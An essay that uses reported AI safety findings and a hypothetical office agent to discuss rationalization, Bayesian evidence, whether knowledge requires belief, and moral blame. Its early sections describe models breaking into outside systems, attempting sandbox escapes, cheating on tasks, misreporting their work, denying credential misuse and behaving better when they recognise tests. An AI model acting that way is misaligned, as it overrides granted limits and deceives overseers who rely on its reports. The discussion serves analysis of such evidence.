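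Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models got into the real systems of outside organisations. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test left them online. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

The improvement since Mythos 5 is harder to interpret because models now also notice tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) says that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they recognise tests.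 *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic's analysis linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, but the company did little to estimate whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

### The best case for doubt

Summerfield and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. The ape researchers were often fond of their animals and eager for a result, and they put too much weight on striking episodes. For example, the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. She may have coined a word, or just signed about the water and then the bird. When Herbert Terrace's team reviewed video of another chimpanzee, Nim, they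 found that many of his signs copied what his teachers had just signed. Summerfield and colleagues think that AI researchers risk repeating these mistakes by relying on anecdotes, describing behaviour without testing a clear hypothesis, and attributing human traits too readily.

Their warning applies to much of the evidence from 2026. O'Rahilly and Kaviani built their scenarios to be tempting. They also found that simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, made models reach outside it up to 96% less often. If telling an agent the rules is enough to stop it, it probably had no strong tendency to break them. Anthropic's four cases came from tests of the models' ability to attack, and the models had been told that the targets they attacked were simulated.

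Some alarming figures also measure what a model can do when told to try, which doesn't show that it would try on its own. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports an AISI experiment in which researchers told Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, to get out of a simulated sandbox without setting off an alarm. The model refused in 64% of runs. When it did try, it succeeded in 45% of its attempts against the weakest sandbox.

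Role-play is another possible explanation. Language models learn from many stories about treacherous machines, and a model in a similar scenario may continue it the way those stories usually go. A sceptic needn't suppose that the model would do the same when used in an office.

Mara could make a respectable argument for doubting that her agent is misaligned. It lacked a permission, found a password in a shared folder and used it. When someone asked about it later, it gave a false answer, as language models sometimes do about their own work. It might never use such a password again once somebody told it which credentials were off limits. We can explain everything in the logs so far without supposing that the agent has an aim of its own.

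### Replies to the sceptics

AISI has tested the excuse that the model thought its targets were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the July test as a simulation and ran the model in it again. The model often concluded that the people it was attacking were part of the test, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, and recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation. This seems right, because an agent that decides on poor grounds that people are simulated could decide the same about a company's customers.

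An experiment on Fable 5.2, which is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, counts against the role-play explanation. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task on which the model sometimes cheated. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. If the model had been cheating because it thought the task was a game, reminding it that it was in a test should not have made it cheat less. The result suggests that tests can make a model look better than it is. However, it comes from a single task and a couple of days' work, and the same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

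The complaint that the evidence is anecdotal was stronger in 2025 than it is now, because the evidence now includes a count (nine runs out of 43) and a comparison between models on the same measure (a fall from 39% to 3.1%). Counts don't show why a model did something, but they make it harder to dismiss the behaviour as a single odd episode.

The sceptics' most important point is probably that these models were only trying to finish their tasks. The two sides partly disagree here about what "misaligned" means. Anthropic contrasts finishing the user's task with pursuing an independent goal, while AISI counts a model as aligned only if it reliably acts as intended, which includes respecting the limits it has been given. Mara's company wants its parcels delivered, but it would reject the aim of delivering them with any credentials the agent happens to find. If the agent's behaviour reliably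 tends toward that aim, P is true even if the agent has no secret plan. One log entry isn't enough to establish that it does.

A glitch and misalignment can also occur together. AISI describes a cybersecurity test that its staff had accidentally made unsolvable. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own test infrastructure. Its response was misconduct even though the test was faulty. So even if Mara finds a real fault in the permission system, that would explain only how the agent could use the credentials, not why it used them or why it denied doing so.

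None of this proves that an ordinary office agent is misaligned. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that undetected, severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. One limit it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A careful person could read all of this and think that Mara's agent is probably sound, so we can't tell from her conclusion alone whether she is rationalizing. We have to look at how she reached it.

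### Stricter standards for unwelcome evidence

One mark of rationalization is examining unwelcome evidence more severely than welcome evidence of the same quality. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) demonstrated this in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*. They gave 48 students, half for the death penalty and half against, summaries of two invented studies. One study compared murder rates in the same states before and after they brought in the death penalty. The other compared neighbouring states with and without it. Some students read that the before-and-after study had found a deterrent effect and that the comparison of neighbours had found the opposite. The others read the reverse. Students on each side tended to find the study that agreed with them more convincing and better conducted, whichever method it used. They also reported that reading both studies had strengthened their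 original views.

Later work has cast doubt on that last finding. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, ran three large survey experiments, one on the death penalty, and found that people on both sides tended to shift their views toward the evidence. Reading the auditor's report is therefore unlikely to make Mara more confident in the agent, though it may move her less than it should.

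Prior beliefs could also explain the difference in standards. *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) argues that common experimental designs don't separate what people want to be true from what they already believe. It can be sensible to look harder for mistakes in a surprising result. In 2011, physicists in Italy measured neutrinos that appeared to travel faster than light. Most of their colleagues suspected an error, and the team later found a badly connected cable. Physicists hadn't checked every measurement that agreed with Einstein so carefully, but it would be odd to accuse them of rationalizing.

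To tell whether Mara is rationalizing or has reasonable doubts, we can look at how she treats a single source. The logging system that recorded the use of the credentials also records, on most days, that the agent did nothing unusual. If she trusts those entries and suspects a logging fault only when an entry is unwelcome, her standard of evidence depends on what the log contains. She could defend this if faults usually produce false alarms. She could quickly check the system's history to find out, and whether she does is also evidence of whether she is rationalizing.

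### Changing explanations, and what would change her mind

Suppose Mara first says that the logging software made a mistake. A technician shows her that it didn't, so she says that the permission system must have given the agent the credentials by accident. When the technician rules that out too, she says that the agent must have misread an instruction. Each explanation is reasonable to suggest, and engineers often find faults by trying another explanation when one fails. But it would be suspicious if she were just as confident in the agent at the end as she had been at the start.

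Suppose she begins with a credence of 0.4 in a logging error, 0.3 in a permission fault, 0.2 in a misread instruction and 0.1 in misalignment. When the technician rules out the logging error, her credences in the other three must keep the same proportions and add up to 1, so misalignment rises from 0.1 to 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. If the permission fault is ruled out too, it rises to 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33. Her credence in misalignment has more than tripled without anyone finding direct evidence for it. If she still says "one in ten", she has moved all her confidence in the failed explanations to a misread instruction and none to misalignment.

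It also helps to ask Mara, before the next audit, what result would make her think the agent was misaligned. She might say "using credentials again after I've told it not to", which is a good answer because her company could check it within a week. A refusal to answer would be only weak evidence of rationalization, since many people with sound opinions have never considered what would refute them. The evidence would be stronger if she named a result, the audit produced it, and she then said it didn't count.

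Her critics should face the same question. Someone convinced that the agent is misaligned may dismiss every clean test by saying that the agent knew it was being tested. Mythos 5.2 considers this possibility so often that this may well be a reason to learn little from a clean test. But if a misaligned agent and a sound one would both have passed, the result leaves P as likely as it was before, so a person who becomes more worried after every clean test is making Mara's mistake in the opposite direction.

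peralice's post contains a good example of innocent doubt. Fable 5.2 had cheated so rarely on a set of tests that when the automatic graders did flag a few solutions as cheating, peralice skimmed them and thought that the graders had bugs. That is more or less what Mara thought about her logs. But peralice then compared the model's descriptions of its solutions with the code, and found that it had misreported some of the numbers it had used. The first guess was wrong without being a rationalization, and peralice gave it up after checking. Mara had a similar chance to check when the auditor rang.

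### Three warnings and Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how much difference a small bias can make. In the rule's simplest form, we multiply the odds of a proposition by a likelihood ratio for each new piece of evidence. This ratio is the probability of getting that evidence if the proposition is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the proposition is false.

Suppose that before any warning, Mara's credence in P is 0.05, or odds of 1 to 19. The numbers here are invented, and someone else could reasonably choose others.

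The first warning is the log entry about the credentials. Mara thinks 40% of misaligned agents would have done something like this by now, and that 10% of sound ones would have because of muddled permissions. The likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.1, or 4. Then the agent denies it. Among agents that have used such credentials, she expects a denial from 60% of misaligned ones and 20% of sound ones, so the ratio is 3. Finally, the auditor tells her he has found something similar in records she hasn't seen. She puts the chance of such a warning at 75% if the agent is misaligned and 25% if it is sound, which again gives 3.

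Now suppose she wants the agent to be sound, and this leads her to halve each ratio. She accepts that each warning counts against the agent, but tells herself that such things happen with good software too.

| | Fair ratio | Credence in P | Shaded ratio | Credence in P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any warning | | 5% | | 5% |
| It used the credentials | 4 | 17% | 2 | 10% |
| It denied using them | 3 | 39% | 1.5 | 14% |
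| The auditor warned her | 3 | 65% | 1.5 | 19% |

If she reads the warnings fairly, the odds that the agent is misaligned end at 36 to 19, and she should think it probably is. Her shaded reading lowers them to 4.5 to 19, so she can say with some confidence that it was a glitch. She could have defended her figure for any single warning if a colleague had challenged it, since nobody knows whether the right ratio for the log entry is 4 or 2. But her errors all favor the glitch, so they multiply, and after three warnings her odds are an eighth of what they should be. Someone who was honest but bad at estimating would sometimes err toward "misaligned".

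Shading causes an even larger error when the warnings are weak. If each warning has a fair likelihood ratio of 2, five of them should raise Mara's estimate from 5% to about 63%. If she halves each ratio to 1, her estimate stays at 5% however many warnings arrive.

Mara might reply that she discounts the warnings because misalignment is rare. That is a good reason to start at 5%, but starting there already accounts for the rarity. The likelihood ratio for the log entry depends on how often sound and misaligned agents each do such things, not on how many misaligned agents there are. If she also lowers the ratio, she counts the rarity twice. The physicists who doubted the neutrinos didn't need to do this, because their starting odds were low enough to justify their doubt.

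She has a better defence if the auditor had seen only the logs that she had seen. She would then learn little from his warning that she hadn't already taken into account, except that an expert reads the logs the same way. If we set the warning's ratio at 1, the fair reading stops at 39%, and she could honestly say that the agent is more likely sound than not. So to decide whether she is rationalizing, we would need to know what the auditor had found, which she would have learned by answering his calls.

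Even the shaded figure of 19% doesn't justify her decision to approve the request. With the earlier figures of ten hours saved if the agent is sound and fifty lost if it isn't, she breaks even when her credence in P is one in six, or about 17%. At 19% she should expect to lose about an hour and a half, before counting any loss to her company.

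## Whether someone can know what they do not fully believe

Suppose Mara's evidence is good enough that a colleague who read it and drew the obvious conclusion would know that the agent is misaligned. Mara might still not know this if knowing requires believing and she only half believes it. She has also spent weeks telling herself that the agent's behavior was a glitch, which might have undone knowledge she once had.

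### Why most philosophers tie knowledge to belief

According to the entailment thesis, anyone who knows a proposition believes it. This is part of the traditional analysis of knowledge, on which a person knows P if P is true, she believes P, and she is justified in believing it. Many philosophers add a condition to rule out luck, since someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock has a justified true belief but doesn't seem to know the time. Philosophers argue much less about the belief condition than about justification and luck. Williamson (2020) explains in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief* that by "belief" they usually mean outright belief and not just some degree of confidence, so a credence of 0.3 in P would not be enough.

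Rose and Schaffer (2013), in *Knowledge entails dispositional belief*, say that people accept the thesis that knowledge entails belief mainly because it seems obvious. If the philosopher G. E. Moore knows that he has hands, then surely he believes it. They also give a theoretical reason, which is that knowing something is an achievement in which a person's mind fits the world, and if someone doesn't believe a truth, their mind fails to fit the world on that point.

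In *Belief through Thick and Thin*, Buckwalter, Rose and Turri (2015) add two arguments that knowledge requires belief. The first is that knowing P is a way of taking P to be true. The second starts from how we challenge assertions. When Mara tells a colleague that the agent is sound, he can challenge her right to say so by replying "you don't know that", "that isn't true" or "you don't believe that". If knowledge requires both truth and belief, the rule that we should assert only what we know would explain why all three replies work. But "you don't believe that" might work only because it accuses her of lying.

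### The examinee who thinks he is guessing

In 1966 Colin Radford offered what became the best-known counterexample to the claim that knowledge requires belief. Jean is certain that he knows no English history. Asked when Queen Elizabeth died, he correctly answers 1603, and he gets many other dates right too, though he feels that he is guessing. To his surprise, he concludes that he knew some history after all. Radford thought that Jean had known the date without believing it. Jean had once learned the date and retained it, so he did not get it right by luck.

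David Armstrong replied that the case was too unclear to test a theory, and other philosophers said Jean doesn't know the date. Radford suspected they had formed their view from too few examples. Neither side had a way to settle what ordinary speakers would say, and the discussion largely died out in the 1970s.

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011) revived it in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*. They think unclear cases can be evidence. If one theory predicts cases in which someone clearly knows P but doesn't clearly believe it, and a rival theory doesn't, then finding such cases supports the first theory. The paper opens with lines from Eugene O'Neill's play *Where the Cross Is Made*, about a man who still looks out for a ship that sank three years earlier. His son says the father knows the ship is lost but won't believe it, because he couldn't believe it "and keep living". The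 father resembles Mara more than Jean does, because Jean merely lacks confidence in his answer and has no motive for doubting it.

### Five stories and a candy bar

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel offered people on the University of Wisconsin-Madison campus a candy bar for filling in a short questionnaire. Each person read one story and answered one yes-or-no question, either whether the main character knew something or whether the character believed it. Thirty people answered each version.

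Kate has studied a date many times, but she panics in an exam when the teacher announces that there is one minute left. Like Jean, she writes "1603" and thinks she is guessing. Ben reads that a bridge is closed, but the next morning he drives toward it as usual. Juliet is Schwitzgebel's professor again, but here she sincerely says that student athletes are capable and treats them as if they were slower. Jamie has just watched a film in which aliens hatch in taps, and she shouts "Don't do it!" when her friend turns on a tap. Tim's wife is having an affair, which he vehemently denies.

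| | Said the character knows | Said the character believes |
|---|---|---|
| Kate, that Elizabeth died in 1603 | 87% | 37% |
| Ben, that the bridge is closed | 67% | 50% |
| Juliet, that the athletes are as capable | 63% | 23% |
| Jamie, that only water would come out | 83% | 30% |
| Tim, that his wife is cheating | 87% | 67% |
| All five stories | 77% | 41% |

The overall gap was statistically significant, as were the gaps for Kate, Juliet and Jamie. The respondents weren't just reluctant to give definite answers. In a control story, 90% said that a man who watches a tree fall in his yard knows that it fell. In another, nobody said that a woman who has no idea her payment went missing believes she will get a late fee.

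The availability of the stronger word "knows" probably doesn't explain why so few people said that Kate believed her answer, though we do avoid saying that some of the guests have left when all of them have. When the researchers changed her answer to "1613", which she can't know because it is false, still only 27% said that she believed it. The researchers also asked 40 other people directly whether someone can know that something is true without believing it, and 21 said yes. They put little weight on this result, because people without training in philosophy sometimes also say that one can know something false.

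### The husband who denies the affair

Tim is the character most like Mara. For two years he has seen strange credit card charges and heard weak excuses from his wife, Diane, who sometimes calls him "Mark". He has overheard her saying "I love you, Mark" on the phone. One night she confessed, but he insisted she was joking, and she agreed. When a friend mentions the evidence, Tim decides the friend is jealous of his marriage. Yet he grows anxious when Diane is late, and he can't stop picturing her having dinner with a stranger.

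Of the 30 people asked whether Tim knows about the affair, 26 said yes. Of another 30 asked whether he believes in it, 20 said yes. By the usual test, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time, slightly above the conventional 5% cutoff. But with only 30 people in each group, a study would fail to detect a true gap of 20 percentage points slightly more than half the time. If one group had answered both questions in these proportions, between 20% and 33% of them would have said that Tim knows about the affair but doesn't believe in it.

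Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel interpret the result to mean that Tim clearly knew about the affair but had only an in-between belief in it. That is possible, but two thirds is a solid majority, and a simpler interpretation is that most people thought Tim believed there was an affair and denied it anyway. Audi would describe him similarly. The husband story is therefore weak evidence against the entailment thesis, but better evidence that people will say someone knows a thing he sincerely denies.

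We can't assume that 87% of people would also say that Mara knows. They might be less willing to say so of her than of Tim, because Diane confessed to Tim, whereas Mara's agent denied using the credentials. But they might be more willing to say that Mara believes, because she has moved her files and warned a friend, while Tim's suspicion hardly affects what he does. He worries and imagines things, but he turns down a woman who flirts with him because he doesn't want to endanger his marriage.

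### Knowledge as a capacity

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel hold that knowledge doesn't require belief. They base their account of what it does require on Ryle's view that "know" is a capacity verb and "believe" a tendency verb. A juggler may have the capacity to keep six balls in the air even if she drops them on most attempts. Similarly, Ben can recall that the bridge is closed, although he tends to forget it, and Juliet can treat athletes as capable, although she usually doesn't. On this view, a person who knows something has the information and can use it to guide her actions, but she believes it only if she also does so fairly consistently.

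This fits Mara well. She uses P when she chooses where to save her files and what to tell her friend, so she evidently can use it. She doesn't use it when she talks to colleagues or answers the agent's requests, so her tendency to use it is mixed. On this account, she knows that the system is misaligned, but it is indeterminate whether she believes it.

The account needs a limit on what counts as a capacity. A good chess player may be able to find a checkmate in three moves, but she doesn't know that it is there until she has found it. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel can say that the player doesn't yet have the information, whereas Ben does. It is harder to tell whether Mara is more like Ben or the player. She may have concluded that the agent is misaligned and then pushed the conclusion away, or she may have noticed only that the logs looked bad and never drawn the conclusion.

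Rose and Schaffer also object that all five characters seem to have the capacity without the tendency, so the account appears to predict a clear gap in all five stories, but only three had one. This objection is less serious than it looks, because the contrary tendency may be stronger in some stories than in others, and small samples produce uneven results.

### Rose and Schaffer's experiments

Rose and Schaffer defend the entailment thesis by distinguishing two senses of "believe". They use "occurrent belief" to mean, in effect, an occurrent judgment, and "dispositional belief" to mean information available to a person's mind for endorsement. The thesis can only be about dispositional belief, because adults know that 7 + 5 = 12 even while they are asleep and endorsing nothing.

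They think that Kate has the dispositional belief. The date is in her memory, and it presumably guides her answer when she "guesses". One might object that a disposition should show itself when something triggers it, and that Kate had no answer ready when she read the exam question. They reply that other things can mask a disposition. A glass wrapped in packaging doesn't break when someone knocks it, but it is still fragile. Similarly, Kate's panic stops her from recalling a date that she will probably remember later that day.

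They first repeated the experiment about Kate, but asked each person both questions. Just over half said that she knew the date and didn't believe it, which strengthened the case against the thesis. Then, to make people think of dispositional belief, they asked whether Kate still believed it "in the sense that she still held the information in her mind", even if she couldn't access it. This time 61% said that she both knew and believed it. When they changed Jamie's story in the same way, 63% gave that answer.

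One could object that this question defines "believe" in a way that guarantees the answer. So in another version, Rose and Schaffer kept the original question but added Dave, who had studied with Kate and was asleep in bed during the exam. They asked about Dave first, and 83% said he believed that Elizabeth died in 1603. Then 47% said that Kate both knew and believed it, the most common response. When a sleeping character was added to Jamie's story, 54% said the same of Jamie. In each of these versions, roughly a fifth of people still said that the character knew but did not believe, which Rose and Schaffer suspect is mostly noise.

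Rose and Schaffer handled Juliet differently, because her conflict is lasting and not a moment of panic. They suspected that people say she knows better because they want to blame her, so they wrote a case without blame. An absent-minded professor thinks it is Saturday, because her phone went through the wash and shows the wrong date, but she still teaches her Wednesday class and holds her office hours. Answers were scattered, and the most common, at 37%, was that she neither knew nor believed that it was Wednesday. Rose and Schaffer take this to show that such cases are unclear in every respect. But the new case differs from Juliet's in more than blame. The professor acts correctly despite a false opinion, while Juliet acts wrongly despite a true one. In this respect the professor is closer to Mara than Juliet is.

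They set aside Tim's story and Ben's because, they say, a story without a statistically significant gap doesn't challenge the thesis. They guess that people find Tim's loyalty both sad and noble, and so are less keen to blame him than to blame Juliet. It is a pity they didn't run new versions of his story, because their explanation of Kate doesn't obviously apply to him or to Mara. Kate's panic passes within the hour and she would be glad to remember the date, whereas Mara calmly rejects P for months, whenever someone raises it.

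Mara's wish to keep the agent might mask her belief, as packaging masks a glass's fragility, or it might have changed what she believes, as tempering makes the glass itself hard to break. Suppose her company retires the agent to save money, so she no longer has anything to defend. If she promptly says that it was always after more access than it needed, her wish was probably masking a belief. If she has to go back to the logs before she can say anything like that, she probably had no such belief to mask.

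### Thick and thin belief

*God Knows (But does God Believe?)* (Murray, Sytsma and Livengood, 2012) was the next paper to challenge the entailment thesis. In one of its examples, Karen learned from her parents that the earth is at the centre of the universe, and she still holds this at university. In her physics exam she marks "The earth revolves around the sun" as true and scores 100%. Of the respondents, 46% said that Karen knows that the earth revolves around the sun but doesn't believe it. Panic can't explain this, since nothing stops Karen from recalling what her course taught her. Murray and colleagues propose that belief requires mental assent and knowledge doesn't. On their proposal, Mara could know P without believing it, because she withholds her assent.

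Some respondents may have meant only that Karen knows which answer her teacher wants. Buckwalter and colleagues instead think the responses reflect two everyday senses of "believe". Someone has a thin belief that P if they simply represent P as true. A thick belief also involves something else, such as being glad that P is true, saying so, or acting on it in a committed way. Karen has the thin belief about the sun but not the thick one, and they argue that knowledge requires only thin belief.

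They tested this by repeating Karen's story in three versions. In the original, only 11% said she believed that the earth goes round the sun. When they added a scene in which she tells friends that she can't deny the evidence, this rose to 61%. When they kept the original story but asked whether "at least on some level" she thinks it, 66% said yes, and the share who ascribed knowledge without belief fell from 37% to 12%. Other studies have found that 10% to 20% of people say that someone knows a falsehood, so 12% is about as low as one could expect.

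People might say yes to almost any question that includes the phrase "at least on some level". To check this, the researchers asked about a student called Sloan, who had attended no classes and picked an answer at random. Only 28% said that on some level he thought it was correct, so the phrase does seem to describe something more than a guess. When the researchers also added the phrase to the question about Karen's knowledge, only 8% ascribed knowledge without belief.

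If Buckwalter and colleagues are right, philosophers who say that Mara knows P without determinately believing it agree with their opponents more than they seem to. Belief in Schwitzgebel's sense includes feeling and conduct, so it is close to thick belief, and nobody in this debate needs to claim that knowledge requires thick belief. The two sides still disagree about whether Mara represents P as true at all. Her advice to her friend suggests that she does. But if she represents P only as possibly true, she merely suspects it, which falls short of even thin belief.

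### Results from Korea and China

Kim and Yuan, in *Cross-cultural Convergence of Knowledge Attribution in East Asia and the US*, translated the stories of Kate, Juliet and Jamie and gave them to 159 people in South Korea and 613 in mainland China. In both countries, people were again more willing to say that the characters knew than that they believed. Kim and Yuan left out Tim's story, so their results don't help settle whether the smaller gap in it was real.

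In *Does Knowledge Entail Belief?* (Park, 2019), YeounJun Park combined a further experiment on Korean speakers with evidence from fields such as primatology, and concluded that the entailment thesis is false. Park and John Turri, who had helped to develop the idea of thin belief, later found in *Knowledge and belief in Korean* (Turri and Park, 2022) that Koreans tended to say that someone knew something without also saying that she believed it. When respondents judged both, their answers about belief depended on their answers about knowledge, and they didn't decide whether she knew something by first deciding whether she believed it.

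These surveys don't settle whether Mara knows P, because a majority can be wrong about what knowledge requires. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel hoped only to show that their view is not strange, so that defenders of the entailment thesis would have to argue for that thesis, and they succeeded. The later experiments also show that people's answers depend heavily on what they take "believe" to mean, so an investigator would learn very little about whether Mara knew P from a bare statement that she did or didn't believe it.

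### How sure a knower has to be

Baumann (2019), in *Knowledge Requires Belief*, thinks that both sides have neglected degrees of conviction. He suggests that knowing P and being said to believe P require different levels of conviction, and that the level needed for knowledge depends on how well the other conditions for knowledge are met. In the same way, a cook can make a good cake from mediocre apples if the dough and raisins are superb. A nervous pupil who has learned an answer very well can know it even though his conviction is too weak for us to say that he believes what he is saying.

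Knowledge sometimes needs more conviction than belief does. Baumann adapts an example about Jones, who has bet heavily on a horse called Papa Clem. Jones arrives after the race, hears good evidence that the horse has lost, and reluctantly believes it. Two minutes later he sees a friend who also bet on Papa Clem and doesn't look disappointed, so he begins to hope again and keeps changing his mind. Baumann says Jones at first believes the horse has lost but doesn't know it, because his conviction is too weak and unstable.

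On Rowbottom's description, Mara is a little like Jones, because her credence in P rises at night and falls at work. But Jones changes his mind when he sees something new, whereas Mara's credence changes with where she is. She might count as believing P at night, but if Baumann is right, her belief is too unstable to be knowledge. If her credence is instead always 0.1, she doesn't know P on Baumann's view, however good her evidence is, because he assumes that belief and knowledge both require a credence of at least 0.5.

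### Whether rationalizing can destroy knowledge

Suppose Mara did know P on the evening she read the logs, and then began to say it was a glitch. If she really talked herself out of believing P, and the entailment thesis is true, she no longer knows it, just as if she had forgotten it. The case is harder if she still believes P at some level but also doubts her grounds for it.

Philosophers call something a defeater if it removes the justification a belief would otherwise have. Imagine a factory worker who sees a part that looks red and concludes that it is red. If a reliable colleague tells her that the part is white, she has what John Pollock called a rebutting defeater, a reason to think she is wrong. If the colleague tells her instead that a red lamp is shining on the belt, she has what Pollock called an undercutting defeater. The part may still be red, but she can no longer tell by looking.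 She can also defeat a defeater, for example by checking the lamp and finding that its light is white.

"It was a glitch" would undercut Mara's evidence, because a log entry produced by a software fault would not be evidence about the agent. If a competent technician had told her that the logging software was faulty, she would have lost her knowledge of P, even if he was mistaken, until someone corrected him. But she thought of the fault herself, and found the idea convincing because she wanted it to be true.

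Some philosophers, including Jennifer Lackey, hold that a doubt can defeat knowledge just because the person has it, however poor her reasons. A nurse might read a child's temperature as 39.5 degrees shortly before leaving for the theatre and decide that the thermometer must be broken. If that reading still leads her to believe that the child has a fever, she is relying on an instrument she thinks is broken. It is odd to call her belief justified when she rejects her only grounds for it.

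One could object that the nurse's mistake is her doubt. The thermometer works, she read it correctly, and her theatre tickets affect neither fact. If she quietly moves the child's bed closer to the nurses' station, many of us would say that she knows perfectly well that the child is ill. The answers about Tim support this objection. He dismisses his friend's evidence for a bad reason, but 87% of people still said that he knows about the affair. His evidence is overwhelming, though, and people might be less willing to say that someone knows when the person's doubts are closer to reasonable.

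It seems better to say that a doubt defeats knowledge only if the person has a reason for it other than wanting it to be true. Otherwise Mara could lose her knowledge by reasoning badly enough, while a more honest colleague with the same logs kept his. This argument isn't decisive, because people do lose knowledge through their own fault, for example by not revising for an exam. And if Mara's glitch theory was a fair reading of the logs, it may have defeated her knowledge even though she also wanted it to be true.

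To know that the agent is misaligned, Mara must also base her belief on the evidence. If she believes it only because she saw a frightening film about robots, she doesn't know it, even though she has logs that would have justified the belief.

### Being in a position to know, and having been obliged to find out

People who say that Mara "must have known" P may mean only that she was in a position to know it. A person is in a position to know P if she has everything she needs and would know P if she thought about it properly. Someone sitting opposite a working clock is in a position to know the time even if he hasn't looked up. If the logs were conclusive and Mara understood every entry, she was in a position to know P even if she never drew the conclusion.

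"She should have known P" means that she had a duty to find out and would have come to know P if she had fulfilled it. This can be true even if she didn't have the evidence. The dupe who never opened the logs should have known what they contain if it was her job to read them. A temporary worker who happens to see the same logs may be in a position to know P without having any duty to look into it.

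The auditor's calls matter most if the logs were not conclusive. On the invented figures used earlier, a fair reader of all three warnings would have a credence in P of about 65%, which few philosophers would consider enough for knowledge. Mara would then have been in a position only to suspect P. If the auditor had records that settled the matter, and her job required her to take his calls, she should have known P. If he had only the logs she had already read, answering would not have given her knowledge, and we could say only that she should have suspected P.

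The table shows whether Mara knows P under each description of her state of mind, assuming that her evidence is conclusive, that any belief she has in P rests on that evidence, and that a doubt she has only because she wants it doesn't defeat her knowledge. If such a doubt can defeat knowledge, she no longer knows P when she also believes that the system is sound, and she may not know P when she merely avows that it is sound. Pretending that the system is sound would make no difference, because a person can pretend that something is false without doubting it.

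| Mara's state of mind | If knowing requires believing | If knowing requires only a capacity |
|---|---|---|
| In-between belief in P | No clear answer, because it is unclear whether she believes P | Yes |
| A credence in P that rises at night and falls at work | Probably not, because it is too unstable | Perhaps, if she could use at work what she thinks at night |
| Belief that the system is sound, with an alief of danger | No | Probably not, because dread alone doesn't give her the information that P |
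| Belief in P, with an alief of trust | Yes | Yes |
| Belief in P and a separate belief that the system is sound | Yes | Yes |
| Belief in P, with a sincere avowal of the opposite | Yes | Yes |
| Belief in P, with a pretense that the system is sound | Yes | Yes |
| False belief that the system is sound, with a suspicion of P | No, though she is in a position to know | No, because she has concluded only that P might be true |
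| An honest mistake about what the logs mean | No | No |

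## What each description implies for blame

Even if Mara doesn't know that the agent is misaligned, she may be to blame for granting the access. In an example by the philosopher Gideon Rosen, Dorfman buys arsenic from a chemist and puts it in his wife's tea, and she dies. The chemist is notorious for selling sugar to would-be poisoners, so Dorfman had no good reason to trust him and therefore didn't know that the powder was arsenic. But he is surely as guilty as if he had known.

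The epistemic condition on blame is what a person must know, believe or be able to find out to be blameworthy for an act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) lists four things the person may need to be aware of: what she is doing, what makes it wrong, its possible consequences, and the alternatives. Mara knows that she is giving the agent wider access and that she could refuse. She would agree, if asked, that a misaligned system can do more damage with more access. So whether she meets the condition depends mostly on her attitude to P.

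Rik Peels and others conclude from cases like Dorfman's that ignorance can excuse only someone who lacks the true belief, not someone who has it but lacks knowledge. A few philosophers think that a true belief rules out the excuse only if it is reasonable, but then Dorfman's gullibility would help to excuse him. Peels also thinks that the belief needn't be conscious at the time. A babysitter who feeds a baby the wrong food because her allergy slips his mind seems to be to blame. On this view, Mara can't plead ignorance if she believes P and merely avows or imagines the opposite. If she doesn't believe P, her ignorance may excuse her, but most philosophers would say that it doesn't if she is at fault for it.

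### Blame for the access and blame for the rationalizing

If a stranger secretly puts arsenic in your sugar bowl and you poison a guest, you are not to blame. But as *On Rosen's MR Skepticism* (2009) points out, you are at fault if you routinely keep arsenic in unlabelled sugar bowls. Your blame for the poisoning then comes from your earlier carelessness.

Holly Smith calls an act that leaves a person ignorant in this way a "benighting act". Suppose Mara lets the auditor's call ring out on Monday, tells herself it was a glitch, and approves the request on Friday. Smith (1983) distinguishes three positions on what Mara did on Friday. Conservatives say ignorance that is her own fault is no excuse, so she is to blame for what she did on both days. Moderates say it excuses her in part. Liberals say it excuses her completely, so she is to blame only for what she did on Monday.

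Suppose Tom, at another company, ignores the same warnings for the same reasons, but his agent never asks for more access. Liberals have to say that he and Mara are equally to blame. The only difference between them is whether the agent asked, which neither of them controlled, though equal blame may seem too kind to Mara.

Luck also affects what happens after Friday. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an essay in which W. K. Clifford imagined a shipowner who stifles his doubts about a rotting ship and sends it to sea, where it sinks with its passengers. Clifford thought the man would be just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. If he was right, Mara's guilt doesn't depend on whether the agent ever misuses its access.

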